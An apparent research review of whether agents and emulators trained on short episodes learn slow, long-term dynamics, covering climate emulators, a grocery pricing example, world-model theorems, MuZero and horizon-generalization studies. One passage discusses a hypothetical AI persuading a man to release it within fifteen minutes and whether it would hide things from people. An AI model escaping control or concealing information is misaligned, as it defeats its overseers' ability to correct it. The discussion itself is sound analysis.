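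*ACE2-SOM* (2024) trained the emulator on climates with one, two and four times the recent carbon dioxide level, then tested it mainly at other levels. The emulator accurately reproduced a climate with three times the recent level, and it did reasonably well when carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years.

The emulators had trouble when carbon dioxide and ocean temperature stopped moving together. Neither changes much in 12 hours, so an emulator has to learn their effects by comparing samples from different years or climates. In nearly all of those samples, high carbon dioxide came with a warm ocean. This is the same confounding as in the grocery chain, and the emulators could not separate the two effects.

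Clark and colleagues tried to separate them by running SHiELD under conditions that never occur in nature. In nine five-year simulations, they warmed the ocean by 1°C a year and reset carbon dioxide every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. They included 30 years of this output in a 90-year training set, which was smaller than those used for the earlier emulators. The results on three tests were as follows.

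| Test | Earlier ACE2 version | New version, with random carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Real ocean temperatures for 1980–2020, carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level | Air near the ground warms by only about 0.3°C, too little | Close to SHiELD |
| Ocean 4°C warmer, carbon dioxide unchanged | Land cools, air over the ocean warms too little | Typical error of 0.22°C |
| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, slab ocean | Lower atmosphere reaches its final state in about 90 days, far too soon | Follows SHiELD for ten years |

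The improvement didn't come from the amount of data. When the team trained the new design on 90 years without the random simulations, it did better than the earlier emulators but still failed to reach the right final climate after the quadrupling, even after ten simulated years. Part of the benefit probably came from a wider training range, since the random simulations included carbon dioxide levels up to 16 times the recent one. But the emulators trained without random data also made the stratosphere adjust almost instantly to levels well within their training range, when it should take a week or so. They had seen hardly any examples of an atmosphere out of balance, so they couldn't learn how fast it returns to balance.

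The new version also learned its heat flows with ocean temperatures supplied from outside, and the team connected it to the slab ocean only after training. It still reproduced ten years of ocean warming. Five-day rollouts can therefore be enough to learn a slow process if its rate can be measured at every step and its causes vary separately in the training data.

Researchers can produce such data only because SHiELD already contains the physics, and nobody can rerun the last 80 years on Earth with random carbon dioxide. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) describes emulators that had only the real record to learn from. A recent comparison project barred carbon dioxide as an input, so each emulator had to reproduce the historical warming of the air from sea ice and ocean temperature alone. Physics-based models can reproduce most of that warming, because a warmer ocean warms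 the air above it. ACE2.1, trained on ERA5, did not learn the trend properly. Versions that received carbon dioxide seem to have relied on its steady rise as a shortcut.

*Variable Masking* proposes hiding some variables during training, which improved forecasts within the training range. Combined with removing the global average, it also improved forecasts in unfamiliar climates. The choice of network may matter too. Clark and colleagues note that two other emulators trained on ERA5 without carbon dioxide, ArchesWeatherGen-V2 and DLESyM, responded more realistically than ACE2.1 to a uniformly warmer ocean. They also expect hybrids such as NeuralGCM, which combine learned components with physical equations, to have some advantage in new conditions because the equations still hold there. But it can be difficult to keep the learned part from interfering with the physical part.

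## Does short-term reward give an agent reason to learn slow processes?

Training penalizes a climate emulator for every temperature it predicts wrongly, even if no decision depends on it. An agent that learns only from reward has no such penalty, so it may have the data to work out a slow process but gain nothing by doing so.

At the grocery in Barton, for example, goodwill is high the day after a low price and low the day after a high one. Independent one-hour records can't reveal this, but suppose the engineer adds the previous day's price to every record. The records then show that, at the same price, an hour brings in half as much the day after a high price as the day after a low one. A world model trained to predict sales would soon learn this pattern, but knowing it doesn't help a policy trained on hourly profit. The high price earns £48 rather than £40 when goodwill is high, and £24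 rather than £20 when it is low, so the policy charges the high price whatever the previous day's price was.

Many agents also have a component that estimates expected reward. That component would have to learn the pattern, since otherwise it would estimate £36 at the high price and be wrong by £12 every hour. So one part of an agent can learn about goodwill while another part, trained on the same data and reward, does not.

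### How slow processes affect the next fifteen minutes

The commenter who disputed tailcalled's claim in 2022 argued that short-term reward often does depend on slow processes. In one example, an AI system has fifteen minutes to get a man called Bob to release it in exchange for a million dollars. Bob hates his job and plans to quit within three months, so he will probably agree. The system needs to know about Bob's plans for the next three months to get him to release it within seven minutes.

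The commenter's other examples work similarly. People put up buildings to use them for years, so a building is evidence of what people want over long periods. The sun hardly moves in fifteen minutes, but even in a short conversation, predicting what someone will do may require understanding day and night.

In these examples, the slow process has already left results that the agent can see, or somebody nearby is acting on expectations about it. But consequences that arrive after the episode can't change the reward. If people discover a lie a week later, an agent trained on fifteen-minute episodes loses no reward. tailcalled predicted that a system trained on such episodes would know what immediately worries or encourages people, and would avoid obvious lies. tailcalled also predicted that it would not foresee when people might conspire against it, or see any need to hide things from people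 in the far future.

Short-term reward can give an agent a small incentive to learn about the long run. Suppose the grocery sells a membership card that lasts a year. At the till, the program can show each customer either the card, which earns £10 if the customer buys it, or a bag of sweets, which earns 50p on average. Nine customers in ten expect to stay in town, and 8% of them buy the card. The others expect to move away and never buy it. Showing everyone the card earns an average of 72p per customer. A program that recognised the customers who were leaving could show them the sweets instead and earn 77p. Information about customers' plans for the next year therefore adds an average of 5p per customer to what the program earns within the minute.

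However, the program could collect the 5p by learning that customers who buy packing tape rarely buy the card. It wouldn't need to learn why people move, how long they stay away or what would persuade them to stay. This leaves open tailcalled's question of how such an agent would learn why people act as they do, unless it can read about them.

The commenter also assumed a perfect learning algorithm. A real program that still loses money by mispricing bread has little reason to learn who is moving house.

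### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the incentive argument. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that is good at achieving a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that anyone can extract the model from the agent's choices. This holds even if the agent has no component that an engineer would call a world model.

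They define a simple goal as reaching one of a set of desired states now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require several of these sub-goals in order, and the number in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem assumes that the same δ applies to every goal of depth n or less, although the proof uses only a small subset of them.

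The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door that opens with probability P at each push. An investigator offers it two ways to succeed:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The investigator can stop watching once the robot presses a button, because the press commits it to an option. If P is 0.3 and k is 2, the red option succeeds 38% of the time and the green one 62%, so a perfect robot presses green. If k is 3, the red option succeeds 65% of the time, so it presses red. The investigator raises k until the robot's choice switches. The value of k at the switch, here 3, is the typical number of openings in ten pushes, and dividing it by ten gives P.

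An imperfect robot may choose the worse option, but only if the two are fairly close. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at any k from 2 to 4, so the investigator's estimate of P would be between 0.2 and 0.4. With a hundred pushes, it would have to switch at a k between 28 and 32. Long goals can therefore reveal an accurate model even in an agent that often fails.

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the outcome. The button adds another, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues' general bound is

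error in P ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error bound is about 0.71 at n = 2 and 0.1 at n = 51, which corresponds to 25 attempts. The bound at n = 2 is uninformative, because always guessing 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. With δ = 0.9, an error of at most 0.1 requires a depth of n = 501.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to these agents, but the procedure still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.034 with goals up to depth 50. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error only to 0.031. For agents trained on 500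 steps, the error never fell below 0.155, because the investigator can't extract knowledge that the agent lacks.

These agents planned with explicit models, which the extraction procedure could not access. The test therefore supports the extraction method, but it is not evidence that an agent built without a model would develop one.

### Agents that care only about the next step

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach at the next step. An observer cannot infer anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

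To choose well, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. Suppose the robot can push the door or pull it. If both actions open the door 1% of the time, either choice is optimal, and the same is true if both open it 99% of the time. Whatever the robot does would be optimal if both actions were equally likely to work, however high or low that probability was. The agent might still contain a model, but its success would not be evidence of one. The pricing policy in Barton also needs only a ranking, namely that the high price earns more this hour.

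### What the theorems imply for short episodes

An agent trained on one-hour episodes falls between the cases covered by the two theorems. It can learn to pursue goals many steps away, but it has no practice with goals that take longer than an hour.

Depth counts sub-goals rather than time, so it doesn't measure this limit. Pushing a door 25 times is a goal of depth 51, but a robot could do it in a few minutes. The goal of eventually halving the grocery's goodwill has a depth of only 1 and takes 180 days. An agent may therefore need an accurate model of only fast events to be good at very deep goals.

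For a slow process, however, the either-or goals need a lot of time. In the earlier system that switches with probability 0.001 per step, 25 attempts will probably include no switch, and so will any number up to 692, because 0.999⁶⁹² is slightly more than a half. Up to that point, a perfect agent makes the same choices as an agent that assumes the system never switches. Each attempt takes at least one step, so a 60-step episode is too short for any either-or goal of this kind to distinguish the two agents. Richens and colleagues acknowledge the general point that an agent with limited depth or a non-zero failure rate need not learn some rare transitions.

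The theorem also relies on goals without deadlines. In the proof, the robot has as long as it needs to return to the door after each push, so its choice depends only on P. In an hour-long episode it might run out of time, so its choice would also depend on how fast it could get back, and the switching point would no longer give P directly.

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The grocery violates the first assumption because nobody measures goodwill. If goodwill is fixed within each episode, the grocery also violates the third, since nothing the program does during the hour can move the shop from high goodwill to low. Even if the theorem applied separately to high-goodwill and low-goodwill hours, it would not imply that the program knows how the shop gets from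 one to the other.

Finally, the theorem derives an agent's knowledge from its skill, but doesn't establish that training on short episodes produces that skill. No program could acquire it from independent hours in Ashby, where goodwill is random, or in Barton. Suppose somebody asks a program to charge either the low or the high price today and have high goodwill tomorrow. In Ashby, either price succeeds half the time. In Barton, the low price always succeeds and the high price never does. A program that chose the high price would do as well as possible in Ashby but always fail in Barton, and it couldn't tell from its training data which town it was in.

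### Hidden states and average performance

Researchers have since relaxed several of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below a half. The method needs this limit because an agent that always chose between the two options by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler either-or goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random.

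The extension to hidden states covers goodwill only if the agent has an unusual kind of goal, one that refers to the true state of the world even if the agent can't see it. The agent could achieve such a goal without ever knowing that it had. To do well, it has to know which option is more likely to succeed while it moves around at random, so its first choice still reveals the transition probability.

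If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes gives the extreme case of a world where every state looks the same. The grocery's reward is profit, which the program observes, so its training resembles this kind of goal more than a goal about hidden states. Cifuentes also warns that the result for hidden states might not hold if the agent is penalized for taking too long, because moving at random would no longer be the best way to succeed. Any training episode that ends imposes some penalty of this kind.

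Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed the requirement that an agent do well at every goal, so that it only has to do well on average. This is more realistic, but it weakens the guarantee for slow processes. Nayebi's bound on the average error in the transition probabilities includes a term at least as large as the average failure rate, and deeper goals don't reduce that term. With an average failure rate of 1%, the bound can't guarantee an average error below 0.01. Mistaking a switching probability of 0.001 for zero would add almost nothing to that average, but it would make the agent completely wrong about the long run.

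When part of the state is hidden, different worlds can look identical to an agent on every goal up to a given depth, as the two towns do. Nayebi therefore asks what the agent must remember, rather than whether anyone could recover the true transition probabilities. If two histories lead to clearly different predictions about what the agent will observe, and the tasks test that difference, an agent that does well must distinguish the histories in its memory. If the tasks come from several regimes, it may also have to track the current regime to do well.

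In the grocery example, this gives the agent a reason to track the level of goodwill during the hour whenever the best action depends on it, but not a reason to learn how goodwill changes from month to month. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depend on the difference.

### Learning only what affects decisions

An agent may do well with a model that is wrong in ways that never affect its choices. Researchers call two models value equivalent if, for the policies and value functions that matter to the agent, they give the same total when the immediate reward is added to γ times the expected value of the next state. Two such models can still disagree about which state comes next.

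*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which reaching the exit is the only reward. A position d steps from the exit has a value of γᵈ, so with γ = 0.9, every position three steps away has a value of 0.729. The agent's values don't show which of these positions a move leads to, and the agent doesn't need to know this to leave by the shortest route.

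A model in which goodwill never changes is almost value equivalent to the true model over an hour, but far from equivalent over a year of overcharging. The incentive to model goodwill correctly therefore depends on how far into the future the agent's value estimates extend. Bootstrapped estimates can extend beyond the end of the episode, as long as the records include changes in goodwill.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that as a model has to serve more policies and value functions, the set of acceptable models shrinks until only the true model is left. The survey also notes that a narrower requirement has a practical advantage, because a small model can be good enough for a limited purpose even if it would simulate the world poorly.

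MuZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, learns a model of this kind. The model turns the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change with each action. It is trained to predict only the rewards, the values and the program's own choice of moves over the next few steps, not to reproduce the next position. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets this training in terms of value equivalence.

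*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the accuracy of such models in 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and in 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. During training, the model predicted 10 steps ahead in the control tasks and 5 in Breakout. Its predictions of total reward were very accurate over the shortest spans, but errors grew steadily within those 5 or 10 steps, even when the agent followed its usual behaviour. Errors were larger for action sequences the agent rarely took. In the control tasks, models from early in training also made large errors when predicting the total reward of policies that the same agents learned later.

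He and colleagues tested whether the models could support planning by removing the learned value estimates and making the planner search up to 16 steps ahead for the pole, 128 for the spacecraft and 32 for Breakout. MuZero's learned policy normally guides its search towards actions to which the policy already gives high probability. Without that guidance, planning failed completely in Breakout and the spacecraft task. It partly worked for the pole, but much less well than the same search using the real rules.

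These planning spans were longer than those used in training, so some failure was likely. The study by He and colleagues covered only plain MuZero in three fully observed tasks without randomness, and training the model to predict future observations as well might produce better models. The agents performed well despite the faults in their models, partly because MuZero learns its values by bootstrapping, so its choices can reflect a distant future that its model can't simulate. The researchers suspect that the model mostly helps the agent represent values and policies better.

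MuZero's poor model doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because each MuZero agent pursued a single goal, such as landing the spacecraft. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) examines how much information a policy that is optimal for one reward contains about its environment, and treats that information as only a partial world model.

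Agents with several goals can learn much more. Letcher and colleagues studied agents that estimate values for more than one goal but have no explicit model. They fitted a model to each agent's values, adjusting it until the value of each action matched the reward plus the discounted value of the state the model predicted would follow. In three versions of a small four-room world, they recovered the rules almost perfectly from agents with 1, 4 and 20 goals respectively. The more random versions required more goals. Across agents, performance and the accuracy of the recovered model had a rank correlation of 0.98.

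They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach just four positions. A new policy trained entirely inside the recovered model was close to optimal at making the arm move at particular speeds, which the original agent had never been rewarded for. So an agent can learn a good deal about a variable that is not part of its reward.

The arm's speed determines where it will be a moment later, so an agent can't reach positions reliably without understanding speed. But the way goodwill responds to prices has almost no effect on what the grocery earns within the hour. A thousand different one-hour goals would thoroughly test the program's knowledge of stock, queues and customers' habits without distinguishing Ashby from Barton, which a single two-day goal could do.

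## How well do agents trained on short tasks handle long ones?

In most experiments on this question, researchers train an agent on short tasks, give it longer ones and count how often it succeeds, without examining its internals. The success rate is only indirect evidence of how accurately the agent models long-term dynamics, because some long tasks don't require such a model. For example, a robot might sort parcels for ten hours, but if each parcel takes ten seconds and has no effect on the next, the robot doesn't need to model anything that takes longer than sorting one parcel.

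Failures are just as hard to interpret, because an agent with a perfect model can still fail. If it carries out each step correctly 99% of the time, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. It may also forget at step 80 something it read at step 5, or it may never have found a successful sequence during training. If only one of two actions is right at each step, an agent choosing at random completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts and a twenty-step task about once in a million.

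*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, reports that success on long tasks increasingly depends on the harness, the software that coordinates the model's work and helps it recover from errors. It is hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the harness. According to the survey, no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer.

### Four routes from 100 days to 10,000

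Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested several ways in which a system that learned to act well over 100 days might also act well over 10,000:

- It could spend today gathering money and other flexible kinds of influence, and tomorrow follow a policy for the days that remain.
- It could apply a short-term predictor over more and more steps.
- It could work out by deduction which actions are good over the longer span.
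- It could repeat a step of abstraction. A system that has learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours and so on up to weeks might group weeks into months in the same way.

Christiano thought many other ways of reasoning, too complicated to list, would also carry over to longer tasks. Training on gradually longer tasks (3 seconds, 30 seconds, 5 minutes) should eliminate those that don't. He therefore feared trained systems would eventually plan over longer periods than any of their training tasks lasted. He also argued that designers should not rely on this, because he didn't expect it to work reliably in the way they hoped.

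The grocery example shows where each route could fail. In Barton, a program that gathered as much money as possible today would charge the high price and start tomorrow with low goodwill, so gathering money first works only if it doesn't use up something that changes more slowly. Over long spans, a short-term predictor turns tiny errors in slow rates into large ones. Deduction can cover any span, but it requires a premise such as "customers remember prices", which can't come from independent one-hour records. Repeated abstraction works if weeks combine into months the same way days combine into weeks. A program could learn to combine hours of trade into days and weeks and still leave out loyalty, which makes little difference until months have passed.

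Gradually longer training would help with all of these. But it removes only the habits that fail at some length the engineers have tried.

### Reaching far goals through near ones

Under certain conditions, agents that succeed at short tasks also succeed at tasks of any length. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) proved this in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* for agents that receive the current state and a goal state to reach. The farther the goal is from the current state, the longer the task.

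The proof depends on a property called planning invariance. A policy is planning invariant if it chooses the same action when heading for a distant goal as when heading for a suitable waypoint. Such a policy gains nothing from breaking the journey into stages.

Suppose a warehouse robot always takes the best first step towards any goal less than 10 metres away, wherever it starts. It is then given a goal 18 metres away. The halfway point on the shortest route is 9 metres away, so the robot would take the best first step towards that point. Because of planning invariance, it takes the same step towards the distant goal. This is also the best step for the whole journey, because the halfway point is on the shortest route. The same reasoning applies after every step, so the robot is optimal for all goals less than 20 metres away. Repeating the argument extends this to 40 metres, then 80, and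 after ten doublings to more than 10 kilometres.

One way to get planning invariance is to have the agent estimate the distance d(s, g) from each state s to each goal g, in terms of how long the journey takes, and always move so as to reduce it. The estimates have to satisfy the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for every waypoint w. In other words, the direct journey can't take longer than a journey with a detour. The distance from s to g may differ from the distance from g to s, since climbing a hill takes longer than coming down. (Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric.) Some neural networks have a structure that guarantees the inequality before any training. Without planning invariance, there is no such guarantee. Myers and colleagues constructed policies that are perfect up to a given distance and fail one step beyond it.

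The argument also needs complete coverage, meaning that the robot must be able to reach every nearby goal from every starting point. The proof doesn't apply to states outside the region where this holds. A policy that moves at random has perfect planning invariance because it ignores the goal, but it is bad at reaching nearby goals and therefore distant ones.

The simplified grocery doesn't meet this condition. None of its one-hour episodes connects high goodwill to low, so the doubling can't begin, however good the program becomes at reaching goals within the hour.

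In practice, some competence disappears at each doubling. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of successes that remain when the distance to the goal doubles. They then add up the success rates over all distances, counting the distance at which success is certain as 1:

reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …

If η is below ½, this equals 1 + η/(1 − 2η), so an agent with η = 0.1 has a reach of 1.125, barely more than the reach of 1 for an agent that can't extend its training at all. If η is ½ or more, the sum is infinite, but an agent with infinite reach can still fail at most distant goals. With η = 0.8, it succeeds at only 11% of goals 1,024 times as far away as its easy ones, and with η = 0.5, at about 0.1%.

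The team estimated η on a simple navigation task, using networks trained on short journeys. A network that measured straight-line distances between its representations of states had an η of about 0.5. CMD-1, a method designed around the triangle inequality, reached about 0.8. Apart from the random policy, methods with more planning invariance generally did better at distant goals.

A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot, which received 27 numbers describing its situation and controlled eight joints. The team trained it on goals at most 10 metres away. Several methods sometimes reached goals farther away, but none did so as reliably as within 10 metres. The team also tested goals up to 50 metres away in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid. CMD-1 again kept more of its success at longer distances than a standard network did.

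This is better evidence of long-range knowledge than most success counts, because the agent's distance estimates are a kind of long-range prediction. But movement follows the same rules 50 metres away as it does 5 metres away. The experiments test whether an agent can combine familiar movements into a longer journey, and they don't include any slow process that the agent would miss on a short one.

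### What shorter tasks leave out

Engineers often make long problems easier by cutting them into shorter ones. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives counterexamples in which this permanently loses information that the agent needs, even when nothing is random, the agent sees the whole state and the data are unlimited. The paper identifies an assumption behind each common method. Counting only the rewards of the next H steps assumes that later consequences wouldn't change the best choice. Learning from short windows of a record assumes that each window contains everything relevant to the decision. Chaining short skills assumes that the best short skills make up the best long plan.

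This is consistent with the result that single steps determine the long run when the agent observes the whole state. Suppose a program can borrow £100 today and must repay £150 in 90 days, and the training method scores each action by the money it brings in over the next 60 days. Borrowing scores £100, however many loans are in the records, because the repayment comes after the 60 days end. A one-step model trained on the same records could predict the repayment when run forward for 90 days, because the debt is part of the state and some of the recorded steps include a repayment.

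Distant goals are also harder to learn from directly. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) finds that, as the horizon grows, the goal provides less and less information about the right action, and the policy starts to rely on irrelevant features of the current state instead. For example, someone leaving London sets off in the same direction for Leeds as for York, so their first steps hardly show why the destination matters. Planning invariance makes use of this overlap, but a network that has to learn from examples how the goal affects the right action may end up ignoring the goal.

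### Short segments in video games

OpenAI Five, a team of bots that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, may seem to show that training on short segments doesn't limit how well agents handle long tasks. Its network learned from segments of play lasting a minute or less, while a game usually lasts more than half an hour. The bots still learned to attack Roshan, the strongest monster in the game. They lose health and time in the fight, and the main prize is an item that revives one player, which helps only if that player dies later.

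However, the bots' episodes, or runs between resets, were complete games. The training procedure cut these games into segments to update the network, so the segments included positions from every stage of a game, along with the later effects of earlier choices. Bootstrapping connected the segments by ending each one with an estimate of how well the rest of the game would go. The bots' success is good evidence that short segments can teach long-range behaviour when together they cover the long run, but it doesn't show what the bots would have learned if every game had stopped after a minute.

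DreamerV3, which learns a world model and then trains its policy inside it, uses even shorter segments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination* that the policy typically learns from rollouts of only 15 steps, and they call such agents "short-sighted". DreamerV3 nevertheless learned to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft, which takes thousands of steps. Again, a bootstrapped estimate at the end of each rollout accounts for rewards from the rest of the task.

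The team's own agent, LS-Imagine, extends the rollout by letting the model jump ahead. If the instruction is to cut down a tree, the model might predict a few single steps and then go straight to a state in which the agent is standing beside the tree. It also predicts how many steps the jump skips and how much reward the agent would have collected during them. The agent decides when to jump by looking for promising areas in the current image. To create training data for this, the team zoomed in on each part of an image, as if the agent were walking towards it, and had another network score how well the resulting clip matched the instruction.

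LS-Imagine did better than earlier agents on a set of Minecraft tasks. But it jumps ahead when its target seems to be in view, so it mostly skips the walk to something already visible. The grocery's program would have no comparable way to predict next year's goodwill from this hour's sales.

### Puzzles and chained sums

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) constructed tasks that differ only in how many actions they require, with the same rules and the same reasoning behind each decision. When they trained language models on these tasks by reinforcement learning, greater length alone made training severely unstable. They attributed this to exploration, because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong, and to credit assignment, which means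 working out which earlier decisions caused the final result.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes shortening tasks from the agent's point of view, either by letting it take larger actions that bundle several steps together or by breaking the overall goal into subgoals. The paper reports more stable training and better performance on Sudoku, on Rush Hour (a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam) and on finding things on websites. Models trained this way also did better on longer versions of the tasks that they hadn't practised.

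So agents can handle tasks longer than the ones they trained on, and training on shorter tasks may even prepare them better. Sudoku and Rush Hour are favourable cases, though, because the player sees the entire board, the rules never change, and later moves introduce nothing new. These are almost exactly the conditions under which short observations determine long-term dynamics.

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) varied task length by chaining school arithmetic problems. The answer to a question about babysitting pay, for example, sets the price of a wallet in the next question. The model receives the whole chain at once and earns a reward only if its final answer is right.

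They used a small language model with 3 billion parameters, which solved 83% of single problems before this training. If its mistakes were independent, it should have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains. It actually solved 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues concluded that a long chain requires skills of its own, such as keeping track of intermediate results. (Some of the gap may have a duller cause, since inserting one answer into the next problem can produce odd numbers that make it harder.)

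Reinforcement learning on single problems raised accuracy on two-problem chains to only 39%, while training on single problems and then on pairs raised it to 56%. Each stage also improved accuracy on chains one problem longer than those used in training. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7%, and after training on chains of up to four, it solved 9.2% of five-problem chains, up from 3.6%. Training only on five-problem chains didn't help with long chains, because the model solved too few of them to learn from.

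This somewhat supports Christiano's idea that training on gradually longer tasks produces methods that carry over. The improvement was large in relative terms, but the model still failed at about five out of six chains that were one problem longer than those it trained on. *R-Horizon* (2025) also chains existing problems together, to test and train larger reasoning models. In both projects, the prompt contains all the necessary information, so a wrong answer suggests faulty arithmetic or bookkeeping rather than ignorance of how the world changes.

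### When a longer task looks different

Agents sometimes seem to fail because a task is long when the cause is a change in what they see. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, using workflows of 4, 8 or 16 operations on tables, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step, the language model saw the tables produced so far and two suggested operations, and had to request the right one, which separate software then carried out. The model could make up to twice as many requests as the workflow needed, which left room for mistakes.

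The team used supervised learning, without rewards or exploration, to train a small model (1.7 billion parameters) to imitate correct four-step workflows. The model completed all 20 four-step test workflows, but its results on longer ones depended heavily on the display.

| Training | Display during the test | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step workflows | Contents of every table | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
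| Four-step workflows | Contents of only the tables needed next | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Workflows of the tested length | Contents of every table | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

After training on four-step workflows, the model completed most of the 16-step ones, with no further training, once the display hid the tables it didn't need. When the display showed every table, the model seemed unable to go far beyond its training length. Four-step workflows never produce a long list of old tables, so the model hadn't learned to ignore one.

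The shorter display also gives the model a hint, because it shows only the tables that the next correct operation uses. To separate the two effects, the team kept every table visible but named the relevant ones, and the four-step model completed 7 of 20 workflows. With the same names and the other tables hidden, it completed 19. Showing more material wasn't enough on its own to cause the failure, since adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step workflows changed the number completed only from 8 to 7 out of 20. The exact cause remains unclear, but the model plainly had the skill needed for each operation.

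Models can fail this way even after training on full-length tasks. Nie and colleagues trained three models on full 16-step workflows with the shorter display. All three completed 50 out of 50 new workflows with that display, but none when every table was visible.

A separate test used ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, and a model with 27 billion parameters. Short tasks had reference solutions of at most 24 actions, and long tasks had reference solutions of 41 to 100. Models trained only on short tasks completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks and 5 of 30 at long ones.

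The drop from 87% on short tasks to 17% on long ones suggests that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over, but the long tasks were also different kinds of experiment, and Nie and colleagues state that the comparison doesn't isolate length. Models trained on a mixture of lengths did worse overall, completing 27 of 90 attempts across short, medium and long tasks, compared with 46 for models trained only on short ones. The two groups also differed in the diversity of their training data and in how the team chose which saved version to test, so these results don't prove that longer examples do harm.

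Given a correct history, the models given mixed training chose the same next action as the reference solution 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the models trained on short tasks. But as with Singh's dot in two rooms, accuracy at each step was a poor predictor of success on the whole task. Agents can also succeed without following the reference solution. At 70% agreement per step, a model would follow a whole 24-step solution about once in 5,000 attempts, yet the models trained on short tasks completed most short tasks. They must have found other routes or recovered from their mistakes.

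### How much of a long record to copy

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied the length of the training records and kept the test the same. Their agent types commands to a computer in a window called a terminal, and learns by imitating a stronger model. They used the same set of completed records for each training run but cut them off after a different number of tokens (the pieces of text, typically shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes). They then gave the agent eight attempts at each task in a standard set.

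| Tokens kept from each record | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 24 | 78 | 10 |
| 8,192 | 25 | 97 | 22 |
| 12,288 | 29 | 111 | 35 |
| 16,384 | 26 | 110 | 51 |

Agents trained on the shortest records tended to give up too early. Those trained on longer records more often diagnosed an error and went on to finish the task. With records longer than 12,288 tokens, this benefit disappeared and the agents started doing unnecessary work. Their successful runs took 12.7 rounds of interaction on average, compared with 10.8 for the agents trained on 12,288 tokens.

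Dang and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. Longer records include late stages of a task that short ones omit, but those stages vary more between records, so the agent needs more data to learn from them. The team first trained an agent on the beginnings of the records, then continued only with the later parts to which this agent already assigned the highest probability. With records of up to 16,384 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using half of the long records still gave 122 successes and reduced training time by 23%.

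Results differ little between 12,288 and 16,384 tokens, and the team's margins of error come only from repeating the evaluation, so another training run might move the peak. Keeping more of each record also gives the agent more text to learn from, which could explain part of the early improvement.

How tasks are shortened also matters. If each task is cut off after 4,096 tokens, the agent never sees the end of a long one, so the problem is missing coverage as much as short length. An engineer could instead take 4,096-token pieces from all parts of the records, as OpenAI Five's training did with its games. A piece from the middle would be useful only if it also included what the agent needed to know about the earlier work.

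### How long training episodes are in 2026

Research groups seem more willing than the largest AI companies to publish the length of their training episodes, so the longest episodes in use may be considerably longer than the published ones. Published lengths vary widely. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) trains models on mathematical problems with a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per attempt, then tests some of them with a limit of 16,000. If the model were rewarded only for a correct final answer, only about 0.2% of attempts on one set of hard problems would be usable for training. The paper's method raises this to about 95%.

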